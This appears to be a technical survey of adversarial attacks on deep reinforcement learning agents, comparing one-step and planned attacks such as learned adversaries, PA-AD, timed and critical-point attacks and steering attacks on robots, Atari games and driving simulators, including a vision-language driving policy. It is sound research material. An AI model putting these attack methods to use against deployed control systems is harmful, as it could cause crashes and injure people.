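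A detector can also have memory. If it adds up suspicious readings and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, the attacker needs to know the running total. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) instead limits how detectable the attack is on average, for an attacker who alters the controller's commands. The best attack under this limit needs no memory, but in general it has to be random. For example, if an attack in some state is twice as detectable as the limit allows, the attacker can use it on a random half of the victim's visits to that state, while a fixed rule would have to use it every time or never.

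An attacker who can't see the full state also benefits from memory, since earlier observations help it infer what the current one is missing. This may be one reason to give an attacker a long history, as He and colleagues do in their 2026 attack. If the attacker sees the full state, the victim has no memory, and the only budget is per step, a history can make a good attack easier to learn but can't make the best possible attack stronger.

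### Learning the attack by trial and error

The Bellman equation is easy to solve on a small grid, but a robot's state consists of continuous numbers, and the attacker usually doesn't know the transition probabilities. Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a second neural network to attack the agent's network.

The attacking network takes the true state as input and outputs a perturbation, which the program limits to the per-step budget. The victim acts on the perturbed state, and the attacking network receives the negative of the victim's reward. After a batch of steps, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, here PPO, updates the attacking network to make damaging perturbations more likely. This method only requires running the victim, not access to its parameters or gradients.

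Zhang and colleagues compared this learned adversary with five older attacks on four simulated robots, and it reduced the return the most on all four. The older attacks included maximal action difference and Robust Sarsa, the one-step attack based on a learned Q-function. On Ant, a four-legged robot, Robust Sarsa reduced the return from 5,687 to 268, and the learned adversary reduced it to −872. In the examples they illustrate, the older attack made the robot stop, while the learned adversary made it move backwards, which the negative return reflects.

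The learned adversary's advantage was smaller on two of the other robots. Robust Sarsa reduced Hopper's return to 794, and the learned adversary reduced it to 636. On Walker2d, the returns were 1,336 and 1,086 respectively, with standard deviations above 500 for both. For both attacks, these are the best results from several training settings.

The same paper uses a small grid to show why better image recognition wouldn't remove the problem. The victim looks up its actions in an error-free table instead of using a neural network, and it always reaches its target when no one interferes. An attacker who can make it mistake its cell for a neighbouring one can send it into a trap again and again, so that its total reward falls without limit.

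### Choosing a direction before choosing the pixels

The learned adversary has to choose a value for every number in the victim's input. Hopper's input has 11 numbers and Ant's has 111, but a game-playing policy that takes four grey images as input has 28,224. Trial and error is a poor way to search so many possibilities, especially since most perturbations hardly change what the victim does.

Sun and colleagues reduced the search by noting that a perturbation matters only through its effect on the victim's action probabilities. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so there are far fewer effects to choose from than images. Their attack, PA-AD, divides the work between two components:

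- The *director* is a learned policy. It looks at the state and decides how to shift the victim's action probabilities, for example towards "left" and away from "fire".
- The *actor* doesn't learn. It uses the victim's gradients to find a perturbation within the budget that pushes the probabilities as far as possible in the director's chosen direction.

If the victim always takes its highest-scoring action, the director picks an action and the actor tries to make the victim take it. The director's reward is the negative of the victim's, so it learns which actions cause the most damage over the whole episode.

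The director chooses only a direction because pushing as far as possible is always good enough. If the attacker changes the victim's behaviour in only one state, the return steadily rises or steadily falls as the change grows, so it is lowest at one end of the allowed range. Sun and colleagues proved that some optimal attack always pushes to the limit, so having the director choose only a direction doesn't rule out an optimal attack.

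The advantage was greatest on Atari games. The table shows some of the results, averaged over 1,000 episodes, for victims trained with the DQN or A2C algorithm. The budget ε is again the maximum L∞ size of the perturbation. "Best one-step" is the most damaging of the four one-step attacks tested on DQN victims, or of the three tested on A2C victims.

| Victim and game | ε | No attack | Random noise | Best one-step | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
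|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | 20 | −11 | 20 | −13 |
| A2C, Alien | 0.001 | 1,615 | 1,629 | 940 | 1,661 | 507 |

PA-AD had the lowest average in all 13 combinations of victim and game that they tested, although its lead in Seaquest against DQN was negligible. The learned adversary did little more damage than random noise, despite having the same number of training steps as PA-AD. **A poorly trained planner can be much weaker than a simple one-step attack.**

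The results on robots were more mixed. The next table gives average returns over 50 episodes for PPO victims from Zhang and colleagues.

| Robot and ε | No attack | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
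| Ant, 0.15 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Both planned attacks reduced the return more than either one-step attack did on every robot. PA-AD was stronger than the learned adversary on three of the four robots, with the largest difference on Ant, whose policy has the most input values. The comparison isn't quite even, because PA-AD uses the victim's gradients and the learned adversary doesn't.

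*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) likewise credits the split between director and actor with making attacks feasible on high-dimensional tasks such as Atari. But not every attack labelled PA-AD has this split. In *CIVA*'s pseudocode, PA-AD trains a single network to output the perturbation, with no director or actor. That version is much closer to the learned adversary of 2021, so its results are weak evidence about the original method.

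### Learning the worst policy first

Qiaoben and colleagues separate the planning from the perturbations. The attacker first trains its own policy to earn as little reward as possible in the victim's environment. This "deceptive policy" acts freely, so the attacker can ignore the victim and the budget at this stage. Then, at each step of the attack, the attacker uses the victim's gradients to find a perturbation that makes the victim's action probabilities resemble those of the deceptive policy.

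For Atari, each deceptive policy trained for 1 million steps, compared with 10 to 40 million for the victims, which suggests that acting badly is much easier to learn than acting well.

A one-step attack assumes that the victim will act normally after the current step. The two-stage attack assumes that it will follow the worst possible policy. The truth lies between these assumptions:

return under the worst policy ≤ U(s) ≤ V(s).

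The two-stage attacker's assumption is nearly right if the budget is large enough to make the victim copy the worst policy closely. If the budget is small, the attacker may set up a later error that it can't induce. In the worked example, suppose the attacker can induce either error at A but has too small a budget to induce any error at C. The worst policy still goes through C, so the two-stage attacker chooses y and takes 0.1 points, while a one-step attacker takes 1. Qiaoben and colleagues prove that their attack is stronger than a given alternative only if the attacked victim stays close enough to the deceptive policy.

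In their experiments, the budgets were usually large enough. On simulated robots, they compared their attack with the learned adversary:

| Robot and ε | No attack | Learned adversary | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.07 | 3,290 | 637 | 112 |
| Walker2d, 0.15 | 4,491 | 880 | −30 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7,102 | −658 | −315 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,861 | −493 | −841 |

The two-stage attack was stronger on three of the four robots, with HalfCheetah again the exception. On Walker2d, the learned adversary's 880 was barely better than maximal action difference's 902 at the same budget. Sun and colleagues used a budget one third as large on Walker2d, so their results there aren't comparable with these.

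In Atari games where one-step attacks already cut a policy's score sharply, the two-stage attack often cut it to zero or close to it. A DQN policy for Space Invaders scored 509 without interference, 79.5 under the best one-step attack and 0 under the two-stage attack. In Qbert, an A2C policy fell from 13,564 to 156 under the best one-step attack and to 47 under the two-stage attack. In Pong, some one-step attacks already made DQN and A2C policies lose every point, so planning could not lower the score further at that budget. These scores are averages over only five episodes.

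### Why learned attackers fall short of the optimum

Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they applied it to their learned adversary, and later results justify this. In theory, the best solution to the training problem of either the learned adversary or PA-AD is an optimal attack, but each method missed it on at least one robot. On HalfCheetah, where all the attacks in the tables had the same budget, the victim scored −660 against the learned adversary and −356 against PA-AD, so PA-AD can't have found the optimum. On Ant, PA-AD was the stronger attack.

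A learner finds a damaging sequence only if it tries that sequence, or something similar, during training. In the worked example, the attacker has to choose the unpromising error y and then, by chance, attack at C before it has any evidence that C matters. Longer sequences are harder to discover by chance. The effect is clear in MountainCar, a small task in which the victim observes just two numbers and has to drive a weak car out of a valley. The lowest possible return is −200. With equal training, Sun and colleagues reduced the return to −199.45 using PA-AD, but only to −128 using the learned adversary. They attribute the difference to the task's sparse rewards, which make exploration difficult. In CartPole, the task of balancing a pole, both methods converged to the same result.

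An attack's strength also depends on its training settings. Sun and colleagues trained the learned adversary on Walker2d with 216 combinations of settings, such as different learning rates. Only one combination reduced the victim's return to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to its normal 4,472. With PA-AD, about 10% of the combinations reduced the return to between 500 and 1,000, and another 10% to between 1,000 and 2,000. This sensitivity may explain why the learned adversary reduced the victim's return on Ant to −872 in one paper and −493 in another at the same budget.

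PA-AD also relies on approximations. For most of the undefended victims, its actor takes a single gradient step, which may not find the perturbation that pushes the victim furthest. If the victim samples its actions from a distribution, the actor also solves a simplified version of its problem, and the proof of optimality no longer applies. Sun and colleagues think these approximations matter less than the difficulty of exploration.

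The return under a learned attack is therefore only an upper limit on the return under the worst attack. One of the Ant policies that Zhang and colleagues had trained to resist perturbations still earned a return of 2,511 under the learned adversary, but PA-AD reduced that return to −1,296 with the same budget. Training a victim against a learned adversary doesn't prepare it for attacks that the adversary fails to find.

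A planner is less likely to be weaker than a one-step attack if it starts from one. PA-AD partly does this, because its actor pushes the victim as far as it can even before the director has learned where to push. At the start of training, PA-AD therefore resembles maximal action difference, while the learned adversary resembles random noise.

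## What can a planning attacker do that a one-step attacker cannot?

A planning attacker can lower the victim's return further than a one-step attacker with the same per-step budget. It can also do serious harm with only a few perturbations by saving them for the right moments, and it can steer the victim towards a goal that the victim would never pursue on its own. A one-step attacker that times its perturbations well can also need fewer of them, but it has almost no means of steering the victim towards a distant goal.

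### Waiting for the right moment

Most moments in an episode aren't worth attacking. An attacker would ideally compare every possible choice of moments, but an episode of L steps offers 2ᴸ choices, or about 10³⁰ for 100 steps. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore used a simple rule. Their strategically timed attack measures how strongly the victim prefers its best action to its worst:

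c(s) = maxₐ π(a|s) − minₐ π(a|s).

The attacker perturbs the observation only when c(s) reaches a threshold β. Suppose a Pong policy gives "up", "down" and "nothing" probabilities of 35%, 33% and 32% while the ball is far away, and 95%, 4% and 1% when the ball is about to arrive. Then c, the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities, is 0.03 in the first case and 0.94 in the second, so an attacker with a threshold of 0.5 attacks only when the ball is close. A DQN victim outputs Q-values instead of probabilities, so the attacker first converts them with a softmax, which gives actions with higher Q-values higher probabilities.

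When it strikes, the attacker looks for a perturbation with an L∞ norm below 0.007 that makes the victim choose its least preferred action. Lin and colleagues tested this on DQN and A3C policies in five Atari games: Pong, Seaquest, Qbert, Ms. Pac-Man and Chopper Command. On average, attacking 25% of the time steps reduced the return as much as attacking all of them. Many later attacks still perturbed every step, and *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises existing white-box methods for doing so indiscriminately.

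The timed attack involves very little planning. The threshold makes the attacker hold back at less important moments, which would be pointless if it had no later chances to attack. But the attacker doesn't consider how many attacks it has left, or whether one attack could prepare for a later one.

### Predicting the damage

A policy can strongly prefer an action even when a different one would do no harm. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found this in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. (They are not the group that developed PA-AD.) The timed attack tended to strike when the car was on a straight. Driving well there earns a lot of reward, so the policy has strong preferences, but the car can easily recover from a bad steering command.

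Their *critical point attack* predicts the damage instead. The attacker first trains a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. At each time step, it uses the model to try out every sequence of wrong actions that it could force over the next N steps. It lets the simulated victim act normally after that, up to step M, and compares the result with the result of no attack:

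damage = |T(state after the attack) − T(state without it)|.

T measures danger, and the attacker has to define it for each task. In TORCS, T is the car's distance from the centre of the track. If the predicted damage exceeds a threshold, the attacker carries out the sequence. Otherwise it waits and repeats the calculation at the next step.

For the racing car, the attacker considered 200 steering angles for a single wrong command and looked three steps ahead. The method identified critical moments with 81.5% accuracy. It tended to attack near corners, where the car is less stable, and one wrong command usually led to a collision or a loss of control.

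The same paper introduces an *antagonist attack*, which does not need a hand-designed measure of danger. A second policy learns by trial and error when to attack and which wrong action to force. Its reward is the negative of the victim's reward, and it can attack only a fixed number of times. The table shows how many attacked steps each method needed to cause a major failure or a large loss of reward.

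| Task | Timed attack | Critical point attack | Antagonist attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS | about 80 | 1 | not tested |
| InvertedPendulum | not tested | not tested | 2 |
| Hopper | not tested | not tested | 1 |
| Walker2d | not tested | not tested | 3 |
| HalfCheetah | not tested | not tested | 5 |

The Atari counts seem to refer to losing one ball, not a whole game, because the six steps in Pong made up 9% of the total, which implies a total of only about 67 steps. The counts also depend on the attacker being able to make the victim take any action it chooses. Sun and colleagues describe the perturbation method they used as succeeding every time, so an attacker with a small per-step budget would probably need more attempts.

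The largest improvement, from 80 steps to 1, is in TORCS, where the attacker forces a single wrong command. Like a one-step attacker, it assumes that the victim drives normally afterwards. It does better than the timed attack because it predicts the command's consequences and waits until they would be severe. In Pong and Breakout, one wrong action wasn't enough to make the paddle miss the ball, so the attacker had to choose two actions together.

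The antagonist needed one more step than the critical point attack in both games. Sun and colleagues say this is because it has to explore without knowledge of the task. Another possible reason is that its policy receives only the current state, not the number of attacks left.

### Learning when to strike

An attacker can also work with a penalty for each intervention instead of a fixed limit. *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) assigns a penalty of 1 to each perturbed step, and the attacker tries to keep the total low while reducing the return as much as possible.

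In *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Pan and Cambria (2022) trained an attacker that chooses only whether to strike at each time step. Half of its reward depends on how far the victim's score has fallen. The other half is the share of attacks that changed the victim's action, minus the share of time steps attacked. They compared this attacker with the threshold rule in five Atari games, using three ways of computing the perturbations. The trained attacker earned a higher reward in 14 of the 15 combinations of game and perturbation method, but the comparison favours it because it was trained to maximise that same reward.

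In their Pong results, the damage was only loosely related to the number of attacks. In three examples, the attacker that perturbed the fewest steps did the most damage. The victim's score, which can reach 21, fell to −9.4 when 56% of the steps were perturbed, to −8.7 at 15% and to −11.4 at 4%.

Li and colleagues also tested trained attackers with new perturbation methods and on a new game. In Seaquest, an attacker that had learned its timing with projected gradient descent scored 0.81 on their measure. It scored the same after switching to the fast gradient sign method, and 0.72 after switching to a third method. But its timing did not transfer to Pong, where it scored 0.04, compared with 0.98 for an attacker trained on Pong. The right moments to attack evidently depend much more on the game than on how the attacker computes the perturbation.

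### Scattered moments or one short window

An attacker who strikes only at critical moments must be able to interfere at any time. In *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Krish and Rahmati (2025) say this assumption is often unrealistic. Someone who gains brief access to a robot's sensors may not be able to return a minute later for the next good opportunity. They also say that finding the best perturbations for such brief attacks can take too long.

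Krish and Rahmati's attack, SequΛ, is restricted to a small number of consecutive steps. On simulated robots with continuous movements, it was as effective as attacks that could spread their steps over the episode. They also found situations in which attacking at scattered critical moments did not do enough damage.

A likely reason is that a walking robot can correct one stumble before the next, but not several in a row. Kos and Song's results in Pong fit this explanation, since perturbing every tenth frame gave the victim time to recover. Consecutive steps also suit a planner, because each perturbation can build on the last before the victim corrects the error. The attacker still has to choose when to start, but may lose little by attacking only consecutive steps. An attacker who jams a control system's wireless link also has to choose between scattered and consecutive steps.

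### Planned delays in a driving simulator

Xiong and Chang tested an attack with planned timing in CARLA, a driving simulator, in a small town with dense traffic. The victim steers and accelerates using a camera image and numbers describing the car's speed and planned route. The attack, called the Split Temporal Adversary, replaces either the current image or the current numbers with real data from ten steps earlier.

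At each step, a learned policy chooses whether to attack and which input to delay. It observes the victim's inputs, the action the victim would take without an attack, and the number of attacks remaining. It receives a reward only when the car collides with something soon after an attack. Because collisions are rare at first, Xiong and Chang train the part that chooses the input only on steps where an attack takes place, and they end each training drive soon after the attacks run out.

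They attacked three victims, one trained with PPO, one with SAC, and one with DARRL. The first two are standard algorithms, and DARRL is a method meant to make driving policies robust to false observations. The attacker could attack at most 30 steps in a drive of at most 50, a much larger budget than in the experiments with one to five attacked steps. The table shows the percentage of drives that ended in a collision, over five sets of 50 drives.

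| Attack | PPO | SAC | DARRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Random delays of one input | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Random delays of both inputs | 12.0 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Timed gradient attack | 16.8 | 16.8 | 32.2 |
| Planned delays of one input | 35.6 | 18.2 | 18.6 |

The clearest evidence that careful timing matters comes from comparing random and planned delays of one input. Both attackers had the same ten-step delay and the same budget. Against the PPO victim, the planner caused collisions in 35.6% of drives and the random attacker in 4.0%, even though the planner attacked less often (24 times per drive versus almost 30). The random attacker's collision rate was lower than with no attack, but the difference is only seven collisions over 250 drives and could easily be chance.

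However, a random attacker is not the same as a one-step attacker, which would at least try to do as much harm as possible at each step. Xiong and Chang's own analysis suggests how it could do this. For small changes, delaying an input alters the victim's action by roughly

sensitivity to that input × change in the input over the delay.

On an empty, straight road, an image from ten steps ago looks much like the current one, but at a junction it may be missing a car. An attacker could estimate how much the old image differs from the current one and use that to choose when to attack and which inputs to use, without considering its later attacks. Xiong and Chang didn't test such an attacker. Their experiment compares well-chosen delays with random ones, so some of the advantage it measures may not require planning.

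The timed gradient attack doesn't fill this gap, because its timing is also learned. It differs from the planned delays mainly in altering the inputs instead of replacing them with old ones. The paper doesn't give the size limit for its perturbations, and a larger limit might have made it the stronger attack against every victim. Against SAC, the two attacks' results were so close that their ranking could be due to chance.

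With the DARRL victim, the order reversed, and the gradient attack caused collisions in 32.2% of drives while the planned delays caused them in 18.6%. Xiong and Chang conclude that robustness to altered inputs doesn't guarantee robustness to delays. But the DARRL victim is poor evidence for this, because the gradient attack caused nearly twice as many collisions with it as with the PPO victim. According to the paper, all the victims trained on clean observations, so this version of DARRL may have lacked the protection the method is supposed to provide. The reversal does show that the best way to disturb the inputs depends on the victim, even when both attackers choose when to attack.

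Xiong and Chang also attacked a driving policy built on a vision-language model, which combines images with a written instruction. The instruction stays fixed throughout a drive, so the planner delayed only the images. Planned delays caused collisions in 62% of drives. Random delays and the gradient attack caused them in at most 2%, the same as no attack. Because the planner had no choice of input, it could gain only from timing. However, the result comes from one policy, and the experiment still lacks a one-step attacker for comparison.

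### Why steering needs a plan

Some attackers want the victim to do something specific. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, give the examples of making a car slow down at a particular crossing to cause congestion, and making a recommendation system promote the attacker's products. An attacker who only lowers the victim's return is unlikely to achieve either. *RAT*, a paper on attacks that impose chosen behaviours, argues that safety tests that minimise reward can also miss the behaviour that matters, because rewards are often too general to capture detailed safety requirements.

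A one-step attacker usually cannot tell how to interfere when its goal is several steps away. Suppose an attacker wants a delivery van to arrive at the attacker's yard, which requires three wrong turns in a row. If the attacker stops interfering after the first wrong turn, the van returns to its route. A one-step attacker assumes that it will stop there, so it expects the van to miss the yard whether or not it forces the first turn. It would see a benefit only at the third junction, which the van never reaches.

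A planner values the first wrong turn because it expects to force the other two. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time and one failure ruins the plan, the van reaches the yard 73% of the time. In the earlier formulas, V for the attacker's goal is zero almost everywhere, while U rises as the van gets closer to the yard.

### Luring the victim to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues called their steering attack the *enchanting attack*. Its aim is to bring the victim to a chosen state after H steps. The attacker first trains a model to predict future frames of the game from the current frames and a sequence of actions. It then plans as if it controlled the victim directly:

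1. It samples 2,000 sequences of H actions and uses the model to predict where each would lead.
2. It keeps the 400 sequences that end closest to the target, and samples new ones that resemble them.
3. After repeating this several times, it selects the best sequence and perturbs the current frame so that the victim takes the first action in it.
4. Once the victim has acted, the attacker makes a new plan from the state that the victim has actually reached.

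Replanning matters because the victim may not take the intended action and errors in the predicted frames grow as the model predicts further ahead. In three of the five games, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time for targets fewer than 40 steps away. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the model's predictions were less accurate.

The targets in these tests were not especially harmful. Lin and colleagues generated them by running the game for H steps with random actions, so each was reachable. They counted an attack as successful if the final image was close enough to the target image. This is a loose test, because two Pong images can be almost identical apart from the position of the ball, and the paper doesn't report how often an undisturbed victim would have passed it. The results show that an attacker can steer a victim over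 dozens of steps, but not that it can reliably cause a particular accident.

### Giving the victim a different goal

Tretschk and colleagues gave the attacker a reward instead of a target state. Their attacker earned a point whenever the victim's ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's line. This goal conflicts with winning, because the opponent often covers the middle. A reward can describe a wider range of goals than a single target state can, including ones the attacker wants the victim to achieve repeatedly.

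The attacker trains a network that adds a perturbation to each observation, treating this network and the unchanged victim as a single player learning to hit the middle. Tretschk and colleagues attacked eight DQN policies, three published by OpenAI and five they trained themselves. Without the attack, the victims hit the middle about 100 times in 40,000 frames. Under attack, they hit it far more often, about as often as policies trained from scratch for that goal. The perturbations were visible, but not large enough to bother a human player.

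For comparison, Tretschk and colleagues combined a planner with one-step perturbations. One of the policies trained from scratch chose an action for the victim, and they used the fast gradient sign method to look for a perturbation that would make the victim take it. They tuned the perturbation size for this combination.

| Victims | Intended actions that the victim took | Compared with the learned attack |
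|---|---|---|
| Five trained by Tretschk and colleagues | 86–95% | About as many hits to the middle |
| Three published by OpenAI | 49–61% | Fewer hits to the middle |

**An attacker can therefore separate planning from computing the perturbations.** Against the first five victims, another policy supplied the plan, so the attacker could steer them with perturbations computed one step at a time. Against the OpenAI victims, the same plans worked less well because the victims often didn't take the intended action. Tretschk and colleagues suspect that longer training and a different exploration schedule made these victims harder to manipulate.

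The combined attack resembles the two-stage attack of Qiaoben and colleagues, except that the planner pursues a new goal instead of the worst possible return. Both attacks may plan a route that depends on an action the attacker can't induce. A network trained together with the victim can learn to avoid such routes.

### Imposing a whole behaviour

Yamabe and colleagues (ICLR 2026) let the attacker specify a goal by recording a few episodes of the behaviour it wants. One network then learns to distinguish these recordings from the victim's behaviour under attack, while another learns to produce false observations that make the two harder to tell apart. The second network is solving the attacker's decision process, but it is rewarded for making the victim's behaviour resemble the recordings rather than for lowering the victim's return. It learns from the victim's responses and doesn't need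 the victim's gradients.

They tested this attack on simulated robot arms from the Meta-World benchmark. Each victim had learned one task, such as opening a window, and the attacker tried to make it do the opposite. The attacker could change each number in the observation by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The attack normally used twenty demonstrations, but four worked almost as well.

The most useful comparison is with a one-step attacker that had the victim's parameters and an already trained policy for the opposite task. At each step, it searched for the false observation that would bring the victim's action closest to that policy's action, without considering later steps. The table shows each attack's success rate over 50 episodes, in percent. The "learned adversary" is Zhang and colleagues' method with a reward for completing the attacker's task.

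| Task imposed on the victim | Random noise | Step-by-step copying | Learned adversary | Imitation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a window | 0 | 8 | 100 | 72 |
| Open a window | 0 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| Close a drawer | 22 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Open a drawer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Close a tap | 0 | 0 | 68 | 68 |
| Open a tap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Press a handle | 2 | 16 | 98 | 100 |
| Pull a handle | 0 | 6 | 92 | 100 |
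| Lock a door | 0 | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| Unlock a door | 0 | 0 | 68 | 64 |

Averaged over the ten tasks, step-by-step copying succeeded 11% of the time, while the two learned attacks each succeeded 58% of the time. The copying attacker had more access to the victim than either learned attacker and knew the ideal action in every state, but in many states it couldn't find a false observation that made the victim take that action. It then settled for the closest action it could induce, even if that led to a state from which the task was harder to complete. The learned attackers could instead look for a route that the victim would follow.

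This also explains why planning combined with one-step perturbations did so well against some Pong victims. The attacker could make those victims take nearly any action it wanted, so it hardly mattered that the plan didn't account for their resistance. An attacker with less control over individual actions has a greater need for a plan that takes its own limits into account.

No attack made a victim open the drawer, and the best success rate for opening the window was 12%. Yamabe and colleagues attribute such failures to how different the two behaviours are. With small budgets, episodes either succeeded or failed completely, possibly because some starting positions required actions that the victim rarely takes. A planning attacker can exploit only the responses that some allowed perturbation will trigger.

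### Making the victim earn more

In another experiment, the attacker tried to raise the victim's reward. Yamabe and colleagues stopped training three simulated robots early, so that they moved at a moderate speed, to represent an owner limiting a car's speed for safety. The attacker tried to make the robots go much faster.

| Robot | No attack | Step-by-step copying | Learned adversary | Imitation attack | Policy to be copied |
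|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,027 | 3,975 | 4,681 | 4,423 | 4,574 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,178 | 2,823 | 4,023 | 3,602 | 3,688 |
| Hopper | 1,405 | 1,673 | 3,056 | 3,198 | 3,513 |

Step-by-step copying worked best on Ant, where it closed about 60% of the gap between the victim and the faster policy. On Hopper it closed only 13%, while the imitation attack closed 85%. With larger budgets, copying became highly effective on Ant but still fell short on the other two robots.

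The learned adversary beat the imitation attack on Ant and HalfCheetah. Yamabe and colleagues think this is because the learned adversary leaves the robot alone when the robot is already moving in the right direction. The imitation attack keeps adjusting the robot's movements to match the demonstrations, which can upset its balance. An attacker trained on reward can therefore learn when not to interfere.

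Steering is harder when the victim takes images as input. In a small maze, the imitation attack raised the average score from 0.44 to 0.94 for a victim that received its position as coordinates, but only from 0.37 to 0.48 for one that received an image of the same maze. With images, the learned adversary did little better, at 0.50, while PA-AD, which uses the victim's gradients to compute its perturbations, reached 0.92. The goal was the same in each case, so the imitation attack and the learned adversary probably failed because they couldn't find effective perturbations among so many pixels, not because planning was hard.

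## What must each kind of attacker know and control?

An attacker's access can matter as much as its planning, as it did in the image-based maze. But planned attacks don't always need more access than simple one-step attacks. Many can work without the victim's parameters, though they require a lot of training first, whereas a simple one-step attack needs those parameters but almost no preparation.

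The table shows typical requirements. Its last two columns describe an opponent in the same environment as the victim and someone who leaves an object there. Neither attacker tampers with the victim's sensor data or actuators.

| | One-step attack on data | Learned planned attack on data | Hostile opponent | Object left in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading the state** | The victim's current input | Usually the true state | What any player can see | Not needed |
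| **Altering data in real time** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Staying connected** | At each attacked step | Until the plan pays off | Has to stay in the game | No |
| **Victim's parameters** | Yes, or a substitute policy | Often not | No | No |
| **Simulator** | Not if the parameters are known | Yes, with the victim in it | Yes, with the victim in it | Only for a planned design |
| **Reward** | Only to estimate harm | Yes, or a goal of the attacker's own | Only who won | Only what counts as failure |
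| **Computing before the attack** | Little | Often millions of practice steps | Millions of practice steps or more | Depends on the design |
| **Computing during the attack** | One or more gradients per step | Often one pass through a network | One pass, or a search | None |

### Reading, altering and staying connected

To perturb an observation, an attacker must read the victim's input, compute a change and deliver it before the victim acts. A one-step gradient attack can work from that input alone. A planner that uses the true state may need information that no sensor records, such as the speed of a car hidden behind a lorry.

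Attackers can rarely edit an agent's observations directly, as Gleave (2020) argues in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*. Other drivers can influence what a car's camera records, but they can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. This objection applies to both one-step and planned attacks, since both require direct access to the observations.

An unreliable connection is a bigger problem for a planner, whose first perturbation may do little harm without the second. Even so, planning may remain the better choice unless the connection is very poor. In the earlier example with errors x and y, the planner did better on average whenever its second perturbation had more than a 9% chance of succeeding. The threshold would be higher if the final loss were smaller or the plan had more steps.

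### Parameters, practice and reward

Attackers differ in how much they know about the victim. Xiao and colleagues distinguish between knowing a network's architecture, knowing its parameters, and being able to query it, which means submitting an input and seeing the output. An attacker needs the parameters to use the fast gradient sign method, but can train an adversary just by observing how the victim behaves under attack.

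The planner instead needs practice. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained hostile opponents for 20 million time steps each. A real machine that acts 20 times a second would need more than 11 days for that many steps, and many of its practice runs would end in a crash. A planner therefore usually needs a simulator and a copy of the victim to run in it. One-step attackers can work without this practice. In *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Wang (2022) assumes that attackers generally can't use the training environment, and proposes a greedy attack that tries to lower the expected return without it. On Atari games, this attack did more damage than the earlier attacks it was compared with.

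A one-step attacker doesn't need to know the reward just to change the victim's action, but does need some estimate of the return to cause the most harm. Attackers who plan ahead also need a measure of success, but they can define their own, such as hits to the middle of the opponent's line in Pong. Gleave's group rewarded its adversaries only for winning.

Planning also moves most of the computing to before the attack. Gleave and colleagues needed about eight hours on four processor cores to train an adversary against one victim, but the trained network can choose each action in a single pass. Xiao and colleagues rate one of their one-step attacks as too slow for real time because it solves a lengthy optimisation problem for every frame. Some planners also compute heavily during the attack. The enchanting attack, for example, tries thousands of action sequences before each step.

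### Why learned attacks go stale

A learned attack exploits the behavior of one particular victim. The victim is part of the environment in the attacker's decision process, so updating the victim changes the effect of each perturbation. The attacker can still use the old attack, but it may no longer work well.

An outdated planned attack can even do less damage than a one-step attack. In the ditch example, suppose the owner updates the car so that it returns to the centre from the edge of the road before a second nudge arrives. The planner's old attack keeps nudging right and takes 1 point per step, while a one-step attacker who nudges left takes 2. The planner has to train again to recover. A one-step attacker who can read the new parameters only has to compute new gradients, but one who relies on a substitute policy may have to replace it.

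How long a policy stays unchanged depends on its owner. Gleave's group points out that operators of safety-critical systems normally validate a policy and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. Freezing it also gives an attacker a fixed target for a long time.

### Working without the parameters

An attacker who can query the victim can estimate its gradient. The method of finite differences changes one pixel at a time by a small amount h, and estimates the gradient for pixel i as

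[J(x + h·eᵢ) − J(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where J is the loss from the fast gradient sign method and eᵢ is 1 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else. With two queries per pixel, an image of 84 by 84 pixels takes 14,112 queries. Xiao's group reduced this to between about 1,200 and 6,000 by testing random pixels first and then searching around those with large gradients. In the racing simulator TORCS, the cheaper version did similar damage. But it was still too slow to repeat for every frame.

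Their "online sequential" attacks therefore reuse one perturbation. The attacker averages gradients estimated on some of the first k frames, then adds the resulting perturbation to every later frame. In TORCS, 10 frames were too few for an accurate estimate and 60 worked reasonably well, while in Pong 10 were enough. The attack was stronger when the attacker used the frames in which the victim's Q-values varied most, which are those where the choice of action matters most. Reusing random noise in the same way had little effect in TORCS. After the opening frames, the attacker no longer has to query the victim or read its input, but still has to alter every frame.

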